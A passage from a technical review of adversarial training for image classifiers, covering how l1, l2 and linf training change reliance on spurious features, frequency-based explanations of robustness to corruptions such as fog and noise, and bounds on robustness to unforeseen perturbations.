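The loss depends on θ only through σθ and the dual norm of θ. Without an attack, θopt minimizes the loss because it minimizes σθ, so ordinary training with enough data produces a model that does not use the spurious features. Under attack, a model with a slightly larger σθ can have a lower loss if its dual norm is sufficiently smaller.

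### Two nearly identical features

Suppose a model has one core feature x₁ and one spurious feature x₂, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.98. The target is x₁ plus noise with σw = 0.1. The model can put a weight of 1 on x₁ or split that weight equally between the two features, which changes its predictions very little. Splitting the weight leaves the ℓ1 norm at 1, reduces the ℓ2 norm to 0.71 and halves the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the resulting losses for ε = 0.2.

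| Attack | Dual norm after dividing | Loss with core feature only | Loss with divided weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| ℓ2 | 0.71 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| ℓ∞, with x₂ tripled | 0.67 | 0.082 | 0.068 |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary has a limited total budget, which it must split between the features if the model uses both. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by the full ε, regardless of how many the model uses. In the last row, x₂ is three times as large, so a weight of 1/6 has the same effect on the prediction as 1/2 had before. The adversary's budget stays the same, so x₂ is harder to corrupt than x₁.

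If the correlation disappears at test time, so that x₁ and x₂ are independent, the mean squared error of the model with divided weights rises from 0.02 to 0.51 without an attack, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.01.

Even a weak ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack shifts some weight to the spurious feature x₂. Moving a weight of 0.1 from x₁ to x₂ raises σθ² only from 0.0100 to 0.0104, but it lowers the ℓ2 norm of the weights by 9% and the largest weight by 10%. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the shift happens only above a sharp threshold. With a single core feature of variance 1, the best model uses x₂ only if the correlation between the two features times the standard deviation of x₂ exceeds 1. The standard deviation must therefore be just above 1.02 at a correlation of 0.98, and above 2 at a correlation of 0.5.

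Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the share of the squared weights on spurious features. Reliance grew with the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, but stayed at zero for ℓ∞ until they scaled up the spurious features. Under strong ℓ1 attacks, it levelled off at the fraction of features that are spurious, because these attacks act as a penalty on the largest weight, which favours equal weights on all features. When they disturbed the correlations at test time, models trained on all the features consistently degraded more than models restricted to the core ones.

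### Tests on trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether image classifiers behave this way, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The networks were ResNets, a standard image architecture, in two sizes, with each size trained at five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets. One of the tests uses ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between images with backgrounds from the object's own class and images with backgrounds from a random class.

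Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same size. The random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the 50-layer network with the largest ℓ2 budget, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary 50-layer network.

This comparison doesn't account for the robust network's lower accuracy (56.1% on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the ordinary one). Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks tend to depend more on backgrounds. A small MobileNet with ordinary training had 67.9% ImageNet accuracy, and randomizing the backgrounds reduced its accuracy from 69.7% to 56.1%, a relative loss of 19.5%. Low accuracy alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one attributed to ℓ2 training. Architecture also matters. An EfficientNet lost 14.9% and a ResNet 7.3%, although their ImageNet accuracies were within half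 a point of each other.

The difference between norms is better evidence. Moayeri and colleagues paired each ℓ2 budget with an ℓ∞ budget that gave roughly the same clean accuracy, and the ℓ2-trained networks still tended to rely more on backgrounds. Results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, are consistent with this. In its training data, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their type. The researchers froze each network and trained only a new final layer on these images. Putting birds on the wrong background then reduced accuracy more for all ten ℓ2-trained networks than for their ordinarily trained counterparts. The same was true of six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks.

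Another test adds noise to either the object or its background and compares how much each hurts the network's performance. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand classes, only ℓ2 training clearly did. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale when classes are finer, because a small change to the background is then enough to suggest a different class. That would fit the ℓ∞ threshold, but they did not measure the scale.

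### Shifts that break correlations and shifts that preserve them

If adversarially trained networks lose extra accuracy because they rely more on spurious features, the extra loss should appear only where the spurious correlations break. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by comparing ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur damage an object and its background alike, with ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed in their own homes from unusual viewpoints. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy was roughly constant across the networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones. However, their ImageNet-C test left out the weather corruptions, and earlier experiments had found that adversarial training makes networks worse on one of these, fog.

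The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to clean accuracy is also a doubtful way to adjust for clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that ordinary models closely follow a straight line when ObjectNet accuracy is plotted against clean accuracy on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with ln(a/(1 − a)). If ObjectNet lowered every model's logit by 1.5, a model with 76% clean accuracy would score 41%, and one with 56% would score 22%. The ratio would fall from 0.54 to 0.39 although both models lie on the same line. A better adjustment is to subtract the ObjectNet accuracy that the line predicts for a robust network's clean accuracy from the network's actual ObjectNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues call this difference effective robustness.

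By that measure, adversarially trained models did well on small changes between neighbouring video frames, which mostly leave the background in place. On one video dataset, they scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction. In absolute terms, however, the 50-layer adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary model.

One adversarially trained model also did well on a shift that breaks correlations. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it scored 22.7 points above the prediction and 5.7 points above its ordinary counterpart. Adversarial training may not explain the whole gain, because this model also had layers designed to remove noise from its internal features. A painting also lacks both an object's usual texture and its usual surroundings. Adversarial training could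 reduce reliance on one spurious feature, such as fine texture, while increasing reliance on another, such as the background.

ObjectNet can't separate these effects because it changes viewpoint and rotation along with the background, and ℓ∞-trained networks are known to be weak against rotations. *ObjectCompose* (2024) tests backgrounds more cleanly by keeping the object and changing what surrounds it. Adversarially trained ResNets lost considerable accuracy under ordinary background changes, but larger training budgets helped when the background changes were adversarial.

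### A spurious cue that helps under attack

Relying on a spurious feature can improve adversarial robustness as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, making most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They then trained networks without adversarial training and attacked them on test images with the same correlation.

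A stronger correlation between tint and class improved clean accuracy, since the tint helps narrow down the class, and improved accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. Changing a red tint into a green one takes an ℓ∞ change of 0.25, about eight times the usual budget, so a small attack can't reverse the cue, and the spurious feature is also a robust one. Brightness worked similarly as a cue.

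A faint spurious cue can make a network easier to attack, while a strong one can make it harder to attack, which contradicts the view that spurious correlations in general cause adversarial vulnerability. But the added robustness from a strong tint depends on keeping the tint in the test images, and a network that relies on it will do worse when the colours are reversed.

### How ℓ∞ training can reduce reliance

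Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ℓ∞ attacks. They study classification with labels y = ±1. In the simplest version, the core and spurious features are both normal with standard deviation 1. The core feature has mean yμ₁, and the spurious feature has mean yμ₂ in a fraction ζ of the training data and −yμ₂ in the rest. The fraction ζ measures the bias of the data, and a feature's separability is its squared mean, μ₁² or μ₂².

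In this model, even the best ordinary classifier uses the spurious feature whenever ζ is above one half, because the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature adds information about the label. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, showed how much the features' separability matters when the bias is 99.9%. On balanced test data, where the spurious feature is uninformative, accuracy was 52.8% when the core feature had a separability of 2 and the spurious feature had 5, but 97.0% when these values were swapped.

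Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change as the classifier changes. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages. They fit a linear classifier to clean data and use its weights to shift every training input against its label. They then fit a second classifier to the shifted data and test it on clean, balanced data. After an ℓ∞ shift, the weights of the second classifier are proportional to

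μ₁ − ε for the core feature and cμ₂ − ε for the spurious one,

where c, between −1 and 1, grows with the bias and shrinks as the core feature becomes more informative.

The shift has two opposing effects. Subtracting the same ε from both weights removes a larger share of the smaller one, which is usually the spurious weight if the bias is moderate or the core feature is easy to separate. But the attack also makes the core feature less informative, which raises c. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it removes the same share of both weights, leaving only the rise in c. The table shows the ratio of spurious to core weight for ε = 0.1. The ℓ2 budget is √2 times as large, following the paper's scaling.

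| Bias ζ | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Ordinary | After ℓ∞ shift | After ℓ2 shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

These cases match the pattern that Wang and colleagues report for a much smaller ε of 0.01. The ℓ∞ shift helps when the bias is moderate, or when the bias is strong but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. Both shifts do harm when the bias is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate. The benefit is small, with the ℓ∞ shift raising accuracy on balanced data from 83.1% to 83.4% in the first row. In the last row, it lowers accuracy from 63.0% to 57.9%.

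For ℓ∞ attacks on a linear classifier, the two-stage method can be exact. The worst ℓ∞ change depends only on the signs of the weights, so if both classifiers' weights have the same signs, the second is trained against its own worst attack. The method fails when ε is too large. With a bias of 55%, both means at 1 and ε = 0.2, the second classifier gives the spurious feature a negative weight, about −0.06 times the core weight, because the attack's shift reveals the label. In real adversarial training, the attack would change direction as soon as the weight became negative, and the best weight would be zero.

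For ℓ2 attacks, the worst attack direction changes with the ratio of the weights, so the second classifier trains against a slightly outdated attack. Wang and colleagues also tried standard adversarial training, with a new attack at each step, and got matching results for both norms. All their experiments used two-dimensional synthetic data, because nobody has a good way to measure or adjust how separable features are in real images.

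### What separates the two accounts

The main disagreement comes from different assumptions about the core features. In the regression of Moayeri and colleagues, the core features contain all the information in the inputs about the target, so an ordinary model with enough data gives the spurious features no weight. Adversarial training can then only leave reliance on the spurious features at zero or increase it. In the Gaussian mixture, the ordinary classifier already relies on the spurious feature, so ℓ∞ training can reduce that reliance.

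Real networks probably resemble the mixture more closely in this respect, since ordinary networks use backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training shrank the background gap of some wider ResNets. They noted that their theory doesn't explain this, although the networks' lower clean accuracy may have left them less accuracy to lose.

The models' results on scale are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Tripling the spurious feature in the first row of the table, noise included, leaves it exactly as informative but makes it harder to attack. Its relative weight after the ℓ∞ shift, measured in the original units, rises from 0.18 to 0.22, slightly above the ordinary 0.21. Wang and colleagues kept the noise fixed and varied only the means, so in their experiments a feature that is easier to separate is also harder to attack. Their results therefore don't distinguish the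 effects of these two properties.

An experiment with an artificial colour cue could test when adversarial training makes a model rely more on spurious features. Researchers could vary the strength of the tint and add random tints in proportion, which would change the cue's scale without making it more informative. Separately, they could hide part of each object, making the tint more useful to ordinary networks. They would then train ordinary and ℓ∞-robust networks with similar clean accuracy and measure how much reversing the tint changes each network's predictions.

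If the mixture explains how the wider ResNets behave, ℓ∞ training should reduce the effect of a faint tint, but only where the ordinary network had relied on it. The regression model instead predicts that ℓ∞ training will increase the effect of a strong tint, even where the object alone identifies the class and the ordinary network had ignored the colour.

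## Which unseen corruptions should become easier, and which harder?

Training on noise or adversarial attacks also changes how well a network handles corruptions it never saw in training. Ford and colleagues observed that both kinds of training help with noise but hurt with fog and low contrast. A linear classifier reproduces much of this pattern if we describe images by frequency instead of pixel.

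### The linear prediction

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves make up the broad light and dark areas, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail such as fur or grain. The Fourier transform turns pixel values into the strengths of these waves, and one can rewrite a linear classifier to have one weight per wave.

Now add Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix C, drawn independently of the image. It changes the margin m by a normal variable with variance wᵀCw, so the error rate at that input is

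Φ(−m / √(wᵀCw)).

If the noise in different waves is uncorrelated and wave k receives variance sₖ, then wᵀCw is the sum of sₖwₖ² over all waves. White noise has the same variance at every frequency, so the sum depends on w only through ‖w‖₂, and the expression reduces to the half-space formula. For any other noise, the error also depends on how much of the noise falls on waves with large weights.

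An input with a low-frequency coordinate of 1 and a high-frequency coordinate of 0.5 has a margin of 2.5 under either the weights (1, 3) or the weights (2, 1). The total noise variance in the table is always 2.

| Where the noise is | Error with weights (1, 3) | Error with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half in each direction (white) | 21% | 13% |
| All in the low-frequency direction | 4% | 19% |
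| All in the high-frequency direction | 28% | 4% |

The weights (2, 1) are proportional to the input, so they are the best choice against white noise here. Training on white noise therefore pushes a classifier from (1, 3) towards (2, 1), and its error in low-frequency noise rises almost fivefold. This shift increases error only if more than 73% of the noise variance is in the low-frequency direction.

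On this input, a linear classifier with positive weights must trade robustness to low-frequency noise against robustness to high-frequency noise. Its error in low-frequency noise depends on m/w₁ = 1 + w₂/(2w₁), and its error in high-frequency noise depends on m/w₂ = 1/2 + w₁/w₂. Changing w₂/w₁ therefore raises one of these quantities and lowers the other.

Training against ℓ2 attacks has the same effect, because the largest ℓ2 change the model can withstand, m/‖w‖₂, rises from 0.79 to 1.12. The argument is weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, because the Fourier transform preserves ℓ2 length but not ℓ∞ size, and the ℓ∞ penalty favours weights on a few pixels. Such weights respond to waves of every frequency. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. If that network relies more on low frequencies, the linear model alone doesn't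 explain why.

### Frequency measurements on trained networks

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed that frequency explains Ford and colleagues' results and tested this in several ways. They first subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and averaged the spectra of the differences. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Relative to this spectrum, noise and many blurs change high frequencies more, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones.

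They then mapped each network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding a single wave of that frequency, with ℓ2 size 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recording the error rate. For a linear classifier, such a map would show the size of each weight. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were far more robust at higher frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues confined noise of ℓ2 size 8 to the nine lowest of the 1,024 frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others, but it did much worse than both in high-frequency noise.

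Attacks also indicate which frequencies a network relies on, because the most damaging ℓ2 change to a linear classifier is proportional to its weights. Attacks on the ordinary network had energy at all frequencies, while those on the adversarially trained network had most of their energy at low frequencies, as photographs do.

The next table gives the accuracies Yin and colleagues report on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, averaged over the five severities. For the last network, a filter removed the high frequencies from every input, and training included no noise or attacks.

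| Corruption | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

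The filtered network tests the account best, because only the available frequencies differ. As predicted, its accuracy rose on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also tried the reverse, a filter that removed only the lowest frequencies. It raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and under contrast changes from 44.5% to 49.1%, while noise training lowered accuracy to 47.4% and 35.8%, respectively.

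Motion blur fits less well. It removes fine detail, yet noise training made it slightly harder. The formula doesn't strictly cover blur, because blur removes detail instead of adding independent noise.

The most quoted comparison is for the severest contrast change, where Ford and colleagues' ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and their adversarially trained one 55.3%. The noise-trained network was only 19.4% accurate. At the mildest contrast change, the adversarially trained network was only eight points behind the ordinary one, about the same gap as on clean images. A reply in the 2019 debate on robust features mistakenly gave the 85.7% and 55.3% figures for fog, where the accuracies at the highest severity were actually 76.6% and 44.2%.

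The measured harm from adversarial training under contrast changes also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. Averaged over severities, the adversarially trained network scored 77.0% in both papers, while the ordinary network scored 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' paper and only 82.3% in Yin and colleagues'. The 5.3-point gap in Yin and colleagues' paper is smaller than the gap in clean accuracy, so on its own it would not be evidence of a conflict. The fog result doesn't have this problem, since both ordinary networks scored about 90%.

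File compression can hide the trade-off. ImageNet-C comes as JPEG files, and Ford and colleagues found that compressing the corrupted images changed the results considerably. In the thickest fog, noise training lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% on uncompressed images, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the published files. In the lightest fog, it slightly raised accuracy on the published files. Under the linear account, a possible reason is that compression adds fine-grained artefacts, so each file contains both a low-frequency corruption that noise training makes harder and a high-frequency one that it makes easier.

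### Noise with the spectrum of fog

A corruption's frequencies do not fully determine whether training on similar noise makes it easier. Fog mostly changes low frequencies. Yin and colleagues measured its average strength at each frequency and trained a network on random noise with matching strengths. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as the covariance formula predicts, but its accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity.

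| Fog severity | Ordinary | Trained on fog-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The account fails most clearly on fog and contrast changes. Its formula assumes noise that is independent of the image and averages to zero, and neither corruption fits that assumption.

If we measure an image's pixel values x relative to its mean brightness, lowering the contrast to a fraction c replaces x with cx. The change is −(1 − c)x, which the image determines completely for a given c. Every frequency component shrinks by the same fraction, so the change has most of its energy at low frequencies only because the photograph does.

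Lowering the contrast never changes the answer of a linear classifier without an offset, however its weights are distributed, because it only multiplies the score by c. With an offset, the answer can change. Suppose w·x = 4 and b = −1.5 for a positive input, so the margin is 2.5. At 30% contrast the margin becomes 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the answer is wrong. The units of a neural network have offsets too. A network that has learned from noisy images to ignore faint patterns may therefore ignore real ones when low contrast makes them faint. Apart from frequency, this could be part of the reason noise training did so much damage under severe contrast changes.

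Fog adds a bright layer that varies slowly across the picture and reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it. Noise with the same spectrum matches fog's average strength at each frequency, but not how the waves combine or how they depend on the image. This noise darkens pixels as often as it brightens them, and it doesn't reduce the object's contrast.

Yin and colleagues suggest a further reason. A network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs hold so much of their information at low frequencies. On ImageNet, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. A network that learns to rely less on low frequencies has to rely more on fine detail, which fog makes fainter.

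### Training on contrast changes and on mixtures

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained on contrast changes instead of low-frequency noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this improved accuracy in fog, frost and altered brightness, and clean error stayed at 11.8%. It also improved accuracy on some kinds of noise but reduced it on blur, which a simple division into high and low frequencies wouldn't predict. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also selects contrast changes plus noise for training, although the alternatives it tested, including structured low-frequency noise, all helped.

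Saikia and colleagues then averaged the predictions of two networks, one specialised for high frequencies and the other for low frequencies. They trained the high-frequency specialist on noise and blur, with a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring values in its first layer. The pair had a mean corruption error of 25.9%, compared with 29.0% for two networks that each trained on noise, blur and contrast changes. Most of the gain came from the penalty, since the specialists' error was 28.4% without it.

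A single network can also become more robust to both low- and high-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations that an automatic search had selected for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because these overlapped with the benchmark's corruptions. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.3% to 86.1%, with gains on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast, and fell slightly on pixelation.

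In the two-coordinate example, no change of weights could have done this. AutoAugment must have given the network different features or larger margins, not just shifted its reliance from one frequency to another. The network was still less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies. Variety in training seems to matter, since training on a single corruption can backfire, as fine-tuning on adversarial fog did in the experiments with 21 attacks.

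*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) added waves of all frequencies to AugMix, a method that blends several randomly transformed copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error rate under the worst single wave of ℓ2 size 2 from 83% to 15%, but average error on CIFAR-10-C fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. On CIFAR-100-C, only impulse noise and the most severe contrast changes became noticeably harder. Robustness to each wave separately again did not protect against a change in contrast.

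### Similarity as a rival explanation

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers the simpler explanation that such gains occur because training on a transformation helps against corruptions that resemble it. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on geometric transformations like this improved on motion blur, while those trained on colour changes didn't.

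To measure resemblance, they describe a transformation t by f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The distance from a set of training transformations A to a corruption is

min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄‖₂,

where f̄ is the average of f over random instances of the corruption. They take the minimum because a network needs few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. A broad set of transformations can therefore help against many corruptions at once, which would explain AutoAugment's success.

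Across 512 combinations of nine basic transformations, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with error for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It worked poorly for brightness, and it didn't predict how well AutoAugment performs on fog.

Mintun and colleagues then assembled ten new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. All seven augmentation methods they tested on ImageNet did worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C. Adding noise in square patches lowered error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new corruptions. Combining AugMix with another broad method, DeepAugment, kept more of its benefit, with errors of 41.0% on ImageNet-C and 48.3% on the new set. Five robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new set.

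Similarity explains gains better than losses. Fog looks nothing like noise, which could explain why training on noise wouldn't help in fog, but not why it lowers accuracy there by 18 percentage points. The frequency account does predict a loss. The two explanations are compatible, and Mintun and colleagues say that frequency can affect corruption error independently of similarity.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

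Several recent results repeat the original pattern. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) includes CIFAR-10-C results for the Push-Pull architecture, which raised accuracy under noise by 14 points on average but lowered it from 70.8% to 64.9% in fog and from 53.8% to 49.7% under contrast changes. The training schedule in *FastDINOv2* (2025), which starts with low-frequency images, had the opposite effect. It made models more robust to low-frequency corruptions but more sensitive to high-frequency ones, so the method adds patches of Gaussian noise to compensate.

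*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) tests the account by removing low frequencies from images after corrupting them. This improved accuracy in light fog by up to 40%. The result is consistent with the failure of training on fog-like noise, because filtering removes much of the fog from an image, while training on noise leaves it there.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the strongest recent evidence against the account. The researchers fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and smoothed the activation functions to make it less sensitive to high frequencies. In the 50-layer network, high-frequency sensitivity fell from 2.06 to 1.36, while low-frequency sensitivity barely changed. For this change, the covariance formula predicts fewer errors in noise and little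 change in fog. Accuracy in fog did change little, from 93.5% to 94.4%, but accuracy under shot noise fell from 38.6% to 26.2%. However, Chang and colleagues measured sensitivity by blending in the high frequencies of another photograph, and a network may respond differently to random noise.

A preference for low frequencies may also be a by-product of robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to resemble activity in the human visual cortex. The more these networks relied on very low frequencies, the better they resisted adversarial attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was even higher, 0.98, for a band of middle frequencies that matters in human vision. Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer one band or the other by scrambling the remaining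 frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Training for low frequencies shifted the networks' reliance much further than brain-based training had, but it made them only slightly more robust, and training for the middle band made them less robust. These tests used adversarial attacks, and nobody has shown that the same holds for fog or noise.

Any account that divides frequencies only into low and high has trouble with the middle range. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart and differed from more robust models mainly in the middle range. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) measured models' frequency preferences, using their accuracy on filtered images, and their preference for shape over texture. It found that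 such biases aren't enough to predict how well a model generalises overall.

### Predictions and results

Accuracies in the table are for CIFAR-10-C unless it says otherwise.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training and adversarial training help against high-frequency noise | Weight moves away from high frequencies | Confirmed: shot noise rose from 68% to 92% and 83% |
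| Both hurt in low-frequency noise | Weight moves to low frequencies | Confirmed: the ordinary network made less than half as many errors |
| Both hurt in fog | Fog changes mostly low frequencies | Confirmed: from 90% to 72% and 73% |
| Both hurt under low contrast | The change has the photograph's own, mostly low-frequency spectrum | Clear for noise training; for adversarial training, clear only at high severity |
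| Training on noise with fog's spectrum helps in fog | Weight moves away from the frequencies that fog changes | Failed: from 74% to 46% in the thickest fog |
| Gains at one end of the spectrum cost accuracy at the other | A linear classifier can only redistribute its weights | Failed for varied augmentation: AutoAugment improved 14 of 15 corruptions |
| Lower sensitivity to high frequencies helps against noise | Noise has less effect on the score | Failed in a CLIP network: shot noise fell from 39% to 26% |
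| Augmentation helps most against corruptions that resemble it | Networks generalise between similar transformations | Mostly confirmed: correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions, and smaller gains on dissimilar ones in ImageNet |

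## Can robustness to an unseen perturbation type be guaranteed in advance?

The frequency account predicts which corruptions should become easier or harder, but some of its predictions fail, and it gives no bound on their error. A guarantee would need such a bound before anyone tests the network on the new perturbation.

### How far containment reaches

For any classifier and any data, robustness to one perturbation set implies robustness to every subset of it, but this covers very little. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 guarantee of radius 0.5 implies an ℓ∞ guarantee of radius only 0.009, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically has an ℓ2 norm eleven times the guaranteed radius.

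Common corruptions also lie mostly outside the ball. If an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, lowering its contrast to a fraction c of the original changes the image by about 13.9 × (1 − c) in ℓ2 norm. A budget of 0.5 therefore covers a contrast loss of at most about 3.6%.

If the ball is enlarged until it contains the corruption, it can also contain images with a different label. Halving the contrast can move a pixel value by 0.25. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so an adversary allowed to change each pixel value by up to 0.25 could turn one into the other.

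*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, even within a single norm, robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. Training at a large budget guarantees some robustness at every smaller one, but it lowers clean accuracy and robustness to small changes.

Guaranteeing robustness to an unseen perturbation type requires an assumption about the classifier, unless the set of changes it already resists contains that type. Suppose a network resists every change in a set S, and no change in S turns a clean image into a foggy one. Someone could alter the network to mislabel every foggy image without changing its risk for S.

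### A bound on the gap between two sets

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) distinguish between the source set S, which contains the perturbations used in training, and the target set T, which contains those the adversary uses. They assume that T includes everything in S plus other perturbations. If neither of two perturbation sets contains the other, T can be their union.

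They split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, and define the variation of h over T as

V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ],

where T(x) contains every version of x that the target allows. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in g's output, and that output by at most K per unit of change in the features, then

adversarial loss for T − adversarial loss for S ≤ ρK × V(h, T).

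The proof compares the worst input in T(x) with the worst input in S(x). Both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition, and the two constants then bound the difference in loss.

Training can't reduce V(h, T) directly because the defender doesn't know T. The theory therefore assumes an expansion function s, which increases from s(0) = 0 and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every extractor the network could learn. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over S also lowers the bound for T. The resulting method, variation regularisation, adds this penalty to the adversarial loss on each image:

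λ × max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂.

An expansion function doesn't always exist. There is none if S contains only the unaltered image, because the source variation is then zero for every network, however much the features vary over T. For linear extractors, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that an expansion function exists from an ℓp ball to its union with another, provided that the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. The constants in the proof are loose. Doubling the radius of an ℓ∞ ball doubles the variation of any linear map, but their upper bound on this growth is at least 111-fold on CIFAR-10.

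They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured source and target variation in 315 versions of an 18-layer network, saved at different stages of training, and could draw a straight line with a fairly small slope above all the points.

The next table shows how the penalty affects CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent. The last column is accuracy under the worst of the training attack, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, local warps and a recolouring attack. The two columns before it also count failures under the training attack.

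| Training | Clean | Training attack | ℓ∞ attack of 12/255 | Local warps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The same, with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| The same, with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty helps against attacks not used in training, but it lowers clean accuracy by up to ten points. Training directly on the target attacks with the max strategy reached 27.2% in the last column.

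### Is the bound tight enough for contrast or fog?

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal used the slopes of their fitted lines to predict an upper limit on the loss for each target. For comparison, a network that always gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30.

| Source and target | Predicted limit | Measured loss | Limit with penalty | Measured with penalty |
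|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 to ℓ∞ 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 to local warps | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
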